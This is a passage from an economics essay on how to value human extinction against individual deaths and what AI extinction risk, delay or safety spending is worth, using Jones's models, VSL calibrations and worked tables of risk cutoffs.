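Dividing both sides by N/ρ leaves (1 − δ)·u(c1) > u(c0), which is the test a single person would apply to a gamble with her own life. Each of the N people gains from the growth and would die in the catastrophe, so a larger population raises both sides by the same proportion. Jones's extinction cutoffs depend on this step.

Population does matter when the benefit doesn't grow with it. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* examines a physics experiment that other researchers had given at most a 2 in 100 million chance of causing a global catastrophe. For one person, that is about the yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. Multiplied by the roughly 6 billion people alive in 2000, it comes to 120 expected deaths, and few people would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

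Someone who cares only about her own survival has no reason to distinguish a 10 percent chance of extinction from the certain death of a random 10 percent of people, since she has a 10 percent chance of dying either way. But Jones concedes that "many people have the instinct that these two risks should not be symmetric" and that this could justify accepting less extinction risk.

### What disappears besides the people now alive

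The equality depends on what happens to births. In Jones's formula, a disaster that kills 10 percent of people also leaves every later generation 10 percent smaller, but real populations can recover. Suppose 8 billion people are alive, humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 years, and the population returns steadily to its old size within 50 years of the disaster. The disaster would cause a loss of 20 billion years of life. The expected loss from a 10 percent chance of extinction would be 800 billion years, 40 times as much. With a 2 percent discount rate, the expected loss from the extinction risk would still be 2.7 times as large as the loss from the disaster.

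Some calculations leave out future people. Jones does this in the main version of his model of spending on AI safety. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, counts only the years that people already alive would lose: 32.5 years each for 7.6 billion people, or 247 billion life-years. Leaving out future people makes extinction look much less bad than it is if it is good that they get to live, but not if creating happy people has no value.

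Including future people creates a different problem, because there may be so many of them. In the version of *The Paradox of Doom* that adds up utility across the whole population, only death and extinction reduce the weight on the future. The total is finite only if (1 − M)(1 + n) is below 1, where M is the yearly extinction risk and n is population growth. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, the extinction risk has to be about 1 percent a year or more. At lower risks the total is infinite, and the model can't be used to work out how much consumption to give up for safety.

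Extinction would also end projects that people expect to outlast them, such as scientific research, religious traditions and family businesses. If a medical researcher dies in a car crash, her colleagues can finish her work, so the wages that workers accept for dangerous jobs don't reflect this loss. The sum is therefore too low for people who care about such projects. Nobody has measured by how much, but a survey could estimate it. If people would pay $500 more to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction than to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of their own death, that would add $500,000 to the value of each life.

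Grief works in the opposite direction. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) recounts an example from Schelling's 1968 essay. A family of four has to fly, and one of the four available planes is defective, but nobody knows which. If they fly separately, one of them will die and the other three will mourn. If they fly together, there is a 25 percent chance that all four die and a 75 percent chance that nobody does. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but flying together nearly eliminates the prospect of bereavement.

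By this reasoning, a 10 percent chance of extinction is better than the certain death of 10 percent of people, which would leave billions of mourners. Any part of a mother's VSL that reflects her wish not to leave her children without a mother also no longer applies if the children die with her. She would pay to save her children too, but the sum already includes their lives separately.

### Catastrophe aversion and fairness

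Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion as a preference for spreading deaths more evenly across possible outcomes when the expected number of deaths is the same. They cite an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die, a 50 percent chance that 400 die, and the certain death of 200. The expected number of deaths is 200 in each case, so all three count equally in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but Sunstein would give priority to preventing the first.

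Surveys mostly find that people prefer the more catastrophic option. Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 results, of which 13 show this preference, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. In one study of the London Underground, 67 percent of respondents thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20 percent thought the single accident was worse.

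These answers can change with the wording of the question. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saved nobody. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain option, but only 22 percent did when the same outcomes were described as deaths.

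People also struggle to feel the difference between large numbers of deaths, an effect psychologists call psychophysical numbing. Someone to whom 1,000 deaths feel less than ten times as bad as 100 will prefer the riskier option, but she may not endorse that reaction on reflection. Most of the surveys involved fewer than 1,000 people at risk, and in all of them somebody would survive, so they are weak evidence about extinction.

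Fairness is another reason for accepting a higher chance of catastrophe. Keller and Sarin asked people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Participants could leave everyone with a 10 percent chance of dying, or leave half the islanders with a 5 percent chance and the other half with 15 percent. Both options have ten expected deaths, but equal treatment makes very high and very low death tolls slightly more likely. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal treatment.

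*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2018) reports that Keeney proved in 1980 that catastrophe aversion always conflicts with sharing risks equally when people's deaths are independent of one another. Extinction is the opposite extreme, because everyone dies together. Everyone faces the same risk beforehand and the same fate afterwards, so extinction is perfectly fair on a purely distributive view. This suggests that fairness is the wrong reason to treat extinction differently from other deaths.

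*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues for catastrophe aversion by analogy with insurance. Since rational people avoid large financial gambles, it argues, N deaths should count as at least N times as bad for society as one. The analogy is weak. People insure their houses because losing $300,000 at once would leave them poor, and each remaining dollar would matter more. The curvature γ already captures this effect, which doesn't imply that the millionth death is worse than the first.

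A planner can still build in catastrophe aversion directly. Suppose she maximises the expected square root of the share of people who survive. A 10 percent chance of extinction scores 0.9 and the certain death of 10 percent of people scores about 0.949, so she considers the certain deaths only as bad as a 5.1 percent chance of extinction. But she would also choose the certain deaths over a 9 percent chance of extinction, which scores 0.91, even though this raises everyone's risk of death from 9 to 10 percent. If people care only about their own survival, they would all object. If they also care whether humanity continues, they might agree with her, but it would be simpler to add a separate value for humanity's survival than to take the square root.

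### Measuring mass death as lost consumption

Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, compare disasters that kill people with disasters that make them poorer. They don't add an intercept to the utility function. They treat a death as if the person had lived on with only a fraction ε of her consumption, and choose ε to match the VSL. If s is the VSL divided by lifetime consumption,

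ε = [1 + s(γ − 1)]^(−1/(γ−1))

If s is 7, the middle of the estimates they cite, and γ is 2, then ε is one-eighth. Dying is then as bad as losing 87.5 percent of one's consumption for life.

Without discounting, s equals the life-year ratio v, and this is the formula for the consumption floor. An intercept makes life at the floor exactly as good as death, so the two methods agree at today's consumption. Both also make the summation assumption, because the total loss is s times the share of people who die. The table shows the fall in everyone's consumption that would be as bad as a given death toll. Martin and Pindyck apply the formula to pandemics, and the last row extends it to extinction.

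| Share of people killed | Equivalent fall in consumption, γ = 2 | Equivalent fall in consumption, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 6% |
| 5% | 26% | 23% |
| 10% | 41% | 35% |
| 50% | 78% | 65% |
| 100% | 87.5% | 74% |

The two methods give different results when consumption changes. Martin and Pindyck assume that the VSL is always seven times lifetime consumption, so if AI made everyone ten times richer, a year of life would still be worth seven years' consumption. With a fixed intercept fitted to the same starting point and γ at 2, it would be worth 79 years' consumption. Martin and Pindyck's method therefore implies that a rich society would be much more willing to risk extinction for further growth than the fixed intercept does.

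The difference also affects their main result. They consider a pandemic that strikes every 50 years on average and kills about 4 percent of the population. With γ at 3, society would permanently give up around 10 percent of its consumption to eliminate the threat. About 40 percent of that willingness to pay exists only because deep recessions are possible. In their model, the utility lost in a death rises when people become poorer, so the prospect of recessions makes future deaths count more. With a fixed intercept, a poorer person gets less utility from a year of life and more from each extra dollar, so the threat of recessions would instead reduce what people would pay to prevent pandemics.

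Martin and Pindyck warn that adding up VSLs overstates what a society would pay to save large numbers of lives. At standard VSLs, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times their estimate of the country's GDP over the next 40 years. They also cite Hugonnier and colleagues, who found a VSL of $8.4 million but a willingness to pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death.

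This is a serious problem only for large risks. Multiplying a 1 percent chance of extinction by a VSL of $10 million gives $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, so the modeller has to calculate the payment from the utility function instead.

### What spending on asteroid defence implies

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tests the summation assumption against government spending. Jones values the remaining life of an average American at $7.5 million when the risk arrives in ten years. Chevalier calculates the value implied by US spending on asteroid defence, which, like work on AI safety, protects people in every country.

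She starts with a 1-in-700,000 yearly chance of an asteroid that could end civilisation. She adds the 1-in-20,000 chance of a smaller "city-killer", multiplied by the 2 percent of the Earth's surface that the United States covers. The total is about 2.4 in a million a year. She guesses that American efforts have halved this risk, a reduction of 12 in a million over ten years. With 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,080 lives in expectation. She puts the cost, generously, at $3 billion, so the implied value of a life is about $0.75 million, a tenth of Jones's figure.

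The estimate is very sensitive to her assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row below the first changes one assumption and keeps the cost at $3 billion.

| Assumption | Implied value of an American life |
|---|---|
| Chevalier's assumptions | $0.74 million |
| The programme cuts the risk by 5 percent, not 50 | $7.4 million |
| The protection lasts 30 years, not ten | $0.25 million |
| City-killers don't count | $1.2 million |
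| The programme stops only city-killers, and one would kill a million Americans | $600 million |

The last row matters because Chevalier's calculation treats a city-killer that hits the United States as if it killed all 340 million Americans. The harmless asteroid whose path NASA's DART mission changed in 2022 was also the size of a city-killer. If the programme does little against larger asteroids, the United States has spent far more per life than standard VSLs justify.

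Chevalier also assumes constant returns, meaning that each dollar reduces the risk by the same amount. If the first dollars achieve the most, the average cost of saving a life is lower than the cost of saving one more life. A government could then spend the right amount, stopping when another life would cost $7.5 million, and still average $0.75 million per life saved. Chevalier acknowledges that weaker returns would raise the implied value, but thinks spending is probably still too low.

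One explanation she offers is that people really do consider extinction less bad than the sum of individual deaths. The evidence for this is weak, because a low implied value is not unique to extinction. Governments and patients also pass up cheap ways to prevent ordinary deaths, such as the extra medical care in Hall and Jones's estimates of the cost per life saved.

Chevalier's second explanation is that the public struggles to judge very small probabilities. This fits better with a 2023 Pew survey she cites, in which 60 percent of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA and only 9 percent opposed it. It also fits the history of the budget. A comment on Lewis's post quotes an earlier estimate that standard VSLs would justify spending $32 billion a year on asteroid defence, when the United States was spending $4 million a year on detection. By 2025, the yearly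 budget was roughly $300 million, according to Chevalier. This 75-fold increase probably reflects better technology and more political attention, since Americans' views on extinction are unlikely to have changed that much.

Chevalier's third explanation is free-riding, in which each country leaves the cost to others. This can explain why most countries spend almost nothing. It is less convincing for the United States, because her calculation counts only American lives. If those lives alone justify more spending, the government has reason to spend more even though foreigners also benefit, unless it expects another country to do the work. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, but its VSL is also about half as high, so she finds that both underspend by a similar proportion.

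Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that low spending on preventing catastrophes is a mistake by the government's own standards. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost up to $400 billion. They estimate that it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe within a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $646 billion even with a low VSL of $7 million and heavy discounting. Their argument can't show that people value preventing extinction at the full sum of individual lives, because it adds up VSLs in the same way as Jones. But it shows that the United States applies a different standard to catastrophes than to road safety.

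Actual spending is therefore a poor guide to how bad people think extinction would be. It is better evidence of how much governments are likely to spend, which is much less than Jones's model implies.

### Adding up lives across countries

At an American VSL of $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death for 8 billion people would be worth $800 trillion. At the global average VSL of 3.76 million international dollars from Pega and colleagues, it would be worth about 300 trillion international dollars. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner multiplied a VSL of $28 million by a future population of 12 billion, for a total of $336 quadrillion. According to Rheinberger and Treich, he chose such a high VSL to reflect the horror of extinction.

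The American figure greatly overstates what people in poor countries would pay. For someone who consumes $2,000 a year, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death would be worth $100,000 at the American rate, or 50 years of consumption. With a VSL of $200,000, which is within Masterman and Viscusi's range for low-income countries, it would be worth $2,000. That is still a full year's consumption, so the most she would pay is even less.

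Her lower VSL mostly reflects her greater need for money. With logarithmic utility and a v of 6 for the average American, her v is about 3, so a year of her life contains half as much utility as an American's. In money, her year is worth $6,000 and the American's is worth $240,000. A planner would therefore give an American 40 times her weight when adding up payments, but only twice her weight when adding up utility.

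To predict what the world would pay for safety, a modeller should multiply each country's population by its own VSL and add the results. To judge how bad extinction would be, she should add up utility and convert the total into money only at the end, using the marginal utility of whoever pays. Applying one American VSL to everyone is wrong for both purposes, unless Americans bear the whole cost on everyone's behalf.

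The differences also make agreement harder, since poorer people would accept more risk for growth. Chevalier worries that if the United States restrained AI development, countries where extra income matters more might speed up and undo the reduction in risk. Sharing the cost could make expensive measures worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion programme that cuts the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their conservative assumptions, it would cost the United States more than it is worth to Americans, but a group of countries could each gain from it if they shared the cost.

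## How the intercept changes the extinction risk worth accepting

If extinction counts as the sum of everyone's individual deaths, population size cancels out. The risk worth accepting then depends on the life-year ratio v, the curvature γ, the discount rate and what AI would do for the survivors. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* works through this with two models. In the first, the danger builds up for as long as AI runs. In the second, humanity faces all of it on the day it adopts AI.

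### Running AI until life is too valuable to risk

In the first model, consumption grows at a rate g while AI runs, and each year of use carries a probability δ of extinction. Society decides in advance how many years to run AI. To keep the mathematics simple, the model treats all the growth and danger as arriving immediately, after which survivors consume the same amount forever.

Running AI slightly longer risks losing flow utility u(c) with probability δ, and raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g·u′(c)c. Society should stop when the two are equal, which is when

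v(c) = g/δ

Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, which he calls "completely made up". Under these assumptions, AI should run until v, the value of a year of life in years of consumption, reaches 10. If v is 6 today and utility is logarithmic, that happens when consumption is 55 times today's level. This takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. If γ is 2 instead, v is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today, and it reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57 percent. AI then runs for four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent.

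The next table repeats the calculation for other values of v.

| v today | Total risk accepted, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| 4.5 | 42% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| 6 | 33% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 9 | 9.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When γ is 1 or more, the curvature affects how long AI should run but not whether to start it. Starting is worthwhile if the yearly risk is below g/v, which is 1.7 percent when v is 6 and 2.2 percent when v is 4.5. The decision can therefore depend on the consumption figure used to calculate v. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, a modeller who divides a $10 million VSL by consumption of $40,000 a year would never switch AI on. One who uses $56,000 would run it for about five years with logarithmic utility, at a total risk of nearly 10 percent. Calibrating v from Swedish lottery winners' life satisfaction gives 9 to 13, and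 most values in that range would rule out AI even at a yearly risk of 1 percent.

### The cutoff for a one-time risk

The second model has a one-time risk instead of a yearly one. Adopting AI either kills everyone immediately, with probability δ, or raises growth permanently. The risk cutoff δ* is the value of δ at which a planner who maximises total utility is indifferent between adopting AI and doing without it.

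Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent with it. People die at a rate m of 1 percent a year. The discount rate on utility minus the birth rate, ρ − b, is also 1 percent. Future utility therefore loses weight at a rate R = ρ − b + m, or 2 percent a year. With today's consumption as the unit and γ above 1, welfare per person alive today is

W = ū/R − 1/[(γ − 1)(R + (γ − 1)g)]

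The planner adopts AI if (1 − δ) times welfare with AI exceeds welfare without it, so

δ* = 1 − W(without AI)/W(with AI)

With γ at 2 and v at 6, the intercept ū is 7, and the calculation is as follows:

- Without AI, W = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325.
- With AI, W = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7.
- The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

The intercept contributes 350 to both futures, so it doesn't affect the gain from faster growth, which is 16.7. But it largely determines the loss from extinction, which is 341.7. Under these assumptions, the cutoff simplifies to 1/(3v + 2.5).

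Jones also considers a singularity, in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite. The second term of W then disappears, and the cutoff is 1/(2v + 2).

| v today | Cutoff with 10% growth, γ = 2 | Cutoff with infinite consumption, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.7% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 12 | 2.6% | 3.8% |

The middle row matches the 2023 working paper. Jones later published the analysis in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), and his August 2025 slides summarizing that article put the cutoff at "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3. The working paper's 1.9 percent for a γ of 3 fits that range, but its 4.9 percent for a γ of 2 does not. With the formula above, a γ of 2 would give a cutoff of 2 percent only if v were about 16.

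The cutoff also depends on how the modeller corrects for the model's low death rate. Keeping the 1 percent death rate and refitting ū to a VSL of $10 million gives a v of 4.5 and a cutoff of 6.3 percent. Raising the death rate to 2.5 percent gives a v of 8.4 and a cutoff of 4.1 percent. Both versions assume that people's own discount rate is 1 percent.

### Why curvature matters more than the intercept

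The table below shows the cutoff for 10 percent growth at different values of v and γ.

| Curvature γ | v = 3 | v = 6 | v = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 36% | 24% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 10% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

Raising γ from 1 to 1.5 lowers the cutoff about as much as quadrupling v does. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), 10 percent growth adds the same amount of utility every year, so faster growth is very valuable and the intercept is a smaller part of what is at stake. When γ is 2, most of the possible utility gain from consumption is reached within a few decades.

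Curvature (γ) also determines how much better infinite consumption is than 10 percent growth. In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones says that 10 percent growth "would be just as good as a singularity". This is roughly right when γ is 2, because the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth and 7.1 percent for infinite consumption. But when γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite utility, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones calls this result unappealing and a reason to favour a γ above 1.

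Evidence from VSLs suggests a lower curvature. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, notes that published income elasticities of 0.5 to 1 imply a γ of only about 0.3 to 0.8. In Jones's models, with v at 6 and a γ of 5/6, which makes VSL proportional to income, the cutoff for 10 percent growth is an extinction risk of 80 percent. At a γ of 0.8 or below, utility with AI grows at least as fast as the planner discounts it, so total utility is infinite and any risk short of certainty is acceptable.

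In the first model, with a γ of 5/6, v stays at 6 however rich people become. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, v never reaches 10, the level at which the planner would stop, so the planner would run AI forever, even though extinction would eventually be almost certain. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the planner would never start.

These results show the danger of extending a curve fitted to the incomes in existing VSL studies to incomes a hundred or a thousand times higher. They don't refute the evidence from those studies, which covers only the lower incomes.

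### When AI also makes people live longer

The intercept matters much less if AI reduces ordinary deaths. Suppose AI cures enough diseases to halve the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year. R then falls from 2 to 1.5 percent. With γ at 2 and v at 6, welfare with AI is 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10), or 458. The cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent, six times as high as before.

| v today | Death rate unchanged, 10% growth | Death rate halved, 10% growth | Death rate halved, infinite consumption |
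|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.7% | 32% | 34% |
| 6 | 4.9% | 29% | 30% |
| 12 | 2.6% | 27% | 28% |
| Extremely high | 0 | 25% | 25% |

A higher intercept makes extinction worse, but it makes each added year of life more valuable by the same amount. As the intercept grows without bound, consumption stops mattering and the planner compares only discounted years of life. A life without AI counts as 1/0.02, or 50 years, and a life with AI as 1/0.015, or 66.7 years. A gamble on the longer life therefore breaks even at a 75 percent chance of survival, or a 25 percent risk of extinction. Faster growth is the only reason to accept a higher risk.

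Including lower mortality also makes the curvature of utility, γ, matter less. With γ at 3 and v at 6, it raises the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk from 1.9 to 26.5 percent. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", so the gain from lower mortality doesn't shrink as people get richer.

Population growth has a similar effect in the first model, according to *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that extends Jones's paper of the same name. If the population grew by 0.5 percent a year while AI ran, this would offset half of a 1 percent yearly extinction risk, and AI would be worth starting at any v below 20 instead of 10. But this calculation treats new people as compensation for the deaths of existing ones, which many people would reject.

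Giving future generations more weight sharpens the contrast. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, so future utility is discounted at 0.55 percent a year. If consumption becomes infinite but the death rate stays the same, the cutoff for a γ of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If the death rate also halves, the discount rate drops to 0.05 percent a year and the cutoff rises to 91 percent. This last cutoff barely depends on v, falling only from 91.4 percent at a v of 3 to 91.1 percent at a v of 12.

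The rise to 91 percent partly reflects population growth, because Jones holds the birth rate constant while people live longer. He gives another example to show that permanent growth isn't essential. If a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, the population eventually doubles. A planner who adds up everyone's utility without discounting would then accept a 50 percent risk of extinction.

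The same logic applies without any future people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only existing people, who would otherwise die of old age or disease. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For example, if AI would increase someone's remaining life from 40 years to 400 without making her poorer, the undiscounted cutoff would be at least 90 percent for any positive v.

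The result depends on how much longer people would live. In Jones's model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. But actual adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age, so halving them at every age would add only about eight years. For someone with 40 years left, the undiscounted limit would be 8/48, or 17 percent, compared with 50 percent when life expectancy doubles. Large cutoffs therefore require AI to slow ageing itself. They also require that society can't get this benefit without taking the gamble, because if researchers could achieve the same medical progress with safer tools, longer lives would be no reason to accept the extra risk.

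### How accepted risk differs between rich and poor people

If everyone has the same intercept, v rises with consumption, so richer people should accept less risk. In the table, everyone's consumption grows at the same rate.

| Consumption relative to US average | Cutoff, γ = 1 | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 2, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-quarter | 42% | 21% | 42% |
| Half | 39% | 10% | 33% |
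| Average | 36% | 4.9% | 29% |
| Twice | 34% | 2.4% | 27% |
| Five times | 32% | 1.0% | 26% |

With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the average accepts about four times as much risk as someone who consumes twice the average. With logarithmic utility, they accept nearly the same risk. They also disagree less if AI extends lives, because a longer life benefits both.

A planner who adds up the utility of these two people gets a cutoff of 6.1 percent. This is closer to the richer person's cutoff than to the poorer person's, even though the poorer person gains four times as much utility from faster growth. The reason is that both would lose about the same amount of utility from extinction.

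In the first model, people who start at different levels of consumption disagree about when to stop running AI. With γ at 2, everyone wants to stop when their own consumption reaches 1.57 times today's American average, or about $63,000. Someone who starts at half the average would run AI for 11 years, at a total extinction risk of 11 percent, while someone who starts at twice the average is already past that level and would never run it.

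SIEPR's article draws two political conclusions from Jones's work. Poorer countries may be more willing to gamble on AI because extra income is worth more to them. The entrepreneurs who build AI may take more risk than the public would like, if they are unusually tolerant of risk. In the model, these entrepreneurs would need a lower γ to accept more risk than the public, since their wealth alone would make them more cautious.

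The high cutoffs at very low incomes are not credible, for the same reason the consumption floor is not. With γ at 2, the cutoff reaches 100 percent at one-fourteenth of average American consumption, or about $2,900 a year. At that level, the model implies that even a life with 2 percent growth is no better than death.

The evidence on VSL also casts doubt on the pattern at higher incomes. If VSL is proportional to income, rich and poor people should accept the same risk. If the elasticity is 0.55, as in Viscusi and Aldy's review, v is lower for the rich. With a v of 6 at the average income, v would be 8.2 at half that income and 4.4 at twice that income. If each person has a separate intercept and γ stays at 2 for future growth, the cutoffs would be 3.7 percent for the poorer person and 6.4 percent for the richer one. The richer person would therefore accept more risk, whereas the model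 with a single intercept predicts that they would accept less.

### What happens when subsistence sets the intercept

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, extend Jones's analysis to AI that takes over the economy and may turn out to have goals that conflict with human survival. They don't fit the intercept to a VSL. Instead, they set flow utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, which is their unit, so that

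u(c) = [c^(1−γ) − 1]/(1 − γ)

This avoids negative utility for anyone above subsistence, but it makes the value of life depend on the unit used to measure consumption. The cutoffs that Growiec and Prettner report imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. If people consume $47,000 a year, subsistence would be one dollar a year.

With logarithmic utility, this gives a v of 10.8, which is high but not absurd. With γ at 1.5, v is about 430 and a life is worth roughly $800 million over 40 years. With γ at 2, v is about 47,000 and a life is worth $88 billion. The table compares the cutoffs at these values of v with those the same model would give if v were 6. It assumes that AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year and the planner discounts utility at 3 percent.

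| Curvature γ | v implied by their calibration | Their cutoff | Cutoff with v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with a γ of 1.5 or 2 would tolerate almost no extinction risk. This result comes mostly from the intercept, though they attribute it to risk aversion. Their text gives the middle cutoff as 0.0028 percent, but their table lists it as 0.0028, which is 0.28 percent.

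Their main addition to Jones's model is that extinction can come later. AI might start out safe and become dangerous as it changes, or as rapid growth causes harm that builds up unnoticed. In one version, extinction is certain to come after a fixed number of years. With γ at 1.5 and the same growth and discount rates, their planner prefers AI to slower growth without extinction only if extinction is at least 196 years away. With v at 6, the figure would be 63 years. The same calibration problem affects their versions with gradually rising risk, so the very low risks they find acceptable there are also hard to interpret.

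### Growing without AI and waiting for safer AI

In Jones's first model, consumption stops growing when AI stops running. *‘The AI Dilemma’* instead allows 2 percent growth after AI stops and lets the danger arrive gradually. With near-logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth under AI and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the best length of time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total extinction risk falls from 31 to 14 percent.

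If the economy would grow even without AI, the case for running AI is weaker, because AI adds only 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10 and extinction destroys a future that would have kept getting better. With a discount rate of 2 percent, AI is then worth starting only if v is below 7 with logarithmic utility, or below 3.5 if γ is 2, compared with 10 in both cases in Jones's original model. So with γ at 2 and v at 6, a planner who would run AI for four and a half years in the original model would never start it here.

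Society can also wait for AI to become safer. Suppose adopting AI today would carry only a small extinction risk. Waiting a year would delay the benefits, but may give researchers time to reduce the risk. The table shows how much a year's delay would have to reduce the one-time extinction risk to be worthwhile, under the assumptions of Jones's second model with 10 percent growth and γ at 2.

| v today | Reduction needed, death rate unchanged | Reduction needed, AI halves death rate |
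|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 percentage points | 0.77 percentage points |
| 6 | 0.20 percentage points | 0.66 percentage points |
| 12 | 0.10 percentage points | 0.59 percentage points |

If AI only speeds up growth, doubling v roughly halves the improvement in safety needed to justify a delay. If AI also saves lives, v again matters much less, because people whom AI would have saved die during the delay.

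The forum post finds less support for pausing. A six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent raises welfare only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9 percent. But if the planner can choose the length of the pause, and each year of waiting cuts the yearly risk by about 10 percent, the best pause is 5 years in one of the post's cases and 13 years in another, lowering the yearly risk to 0.6 and 0.27 percent respectively. The post was corrected in August 2025 because a code error had missed some cases in which pausing is worthwhile.

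How fast safety research reduces risk is probably a bigger uncertainty than v. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, better AI and safety research. In the main scenario, which relies on forecasters' judgments, developing AI at full speed has a 75 percent probability of causing an irreversible loss of human control. Doing safety research first, which delays each stage of development by at most a year, lowers this to 8 percent. This reduction of 67 percentage points is so far above those in the table that the delay would be worthwhile at any plausible v.

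Whether to go ahead after the delay is a closer call. If loss of control meant extinction, an 8 percent risk would still exceed the 4.9 percent cutoff for a γ of 2 and a v of 6. It would be acceptable only if v were below about 3.3, or if AI also made people live considerably longer. Gan doesn't make this comparison, because he reports risk and the cost to customers separately, so he doesn't need an intercept.

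### Objections to the cutoffs

In Jones's models, everyone's consumption grows equally. In *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader calls this assumption naive. If only half the population benefited from faster growth, the planner's cutoff with γ at 2 and v at 6 would fall from 4.9 to 2.5 percent. The other half would gain nothing, so their cutoff would be zero. Redistribution could restore the original cutoff, but only if governments could tax the gains.

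Extinction could carry a penalty beyond everyone's utility falling to zero. If that penalty were as large as the loss of all the individual lives, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk would halve to 2.4 percent. If AI only speeds up growth, doubling v has almost the same effect. If AI also extends lives, doubling v lowers the cutoff much less than the penalty does, because a higher v makes the added years more valuable. With the death rate halved, the penalty would lower the cutoff from 29 to 14.5 percent, while doubling v would lower it only to 27 percent.

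A third reader objects that today's link between wealth and wellbeing is weak evidence about digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. This is a serious problem for both sides of the calculation. The value of extra consumption might fall more slowly for such minds than it does for people, which would raise the cutoff. But if vast numbers of them could exist even without the gamble, extinction would destroy far more than the lives in Jones's model. A VSL estimated from American workers can't determine how much these minds would gain from extra consumption or how much would be lost if they never existed.

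The models also treat the probability of extinction as known. Lashkari suggests that society might be averse to ambiguity, meaning that it judges each option by the worst plausible probability. Such a planner with a cutoff of 4.9 percent would reject AI if experts' estimates ranged from 1 to 10 percent, even if they averaged 3 percent. He also points out that society learns about the danger as it adopts AI, which could favour starting slowly.

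Finally, there may be no planner who can apply the cutoff. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build AI with human-level abilities. When the market is large enough, the firms race even though building such an AI has a negative expected value for them. A higher v would make the outcome worse for everyone, but it would not necessarily stop the race.

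## How much it is worth paying to reduce AI extinction risk

A risk cutoff is useful to a society that can still choose whether to adopt AI. If companies are going to build it anyway, the remaining choice is how much to spend on making it safer. The simplest way to set a limit on that spending is to multiply the risk by the VSL. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 percent risk of extinction is worth $100,000 per person, or $34 trillion for 340 million Americans.

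That is more than a year of US GDP. For a 10 percent risk, the same calculation gives $1 million per person, which few people could pay. The calculation fails for large risks because each dollar a person gives up hurts more than the last.

### The largest share of consumption worth giving up

Suppose a person faces a one-time extinction risk δ today, and could remove it by giving up a share α of her consumption in every future year. At the most she would pay, she is indifferent between consuming less in safety and consuming as much as now with the risk:

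u((1 − α)c) = (1 − δ)·u(c)

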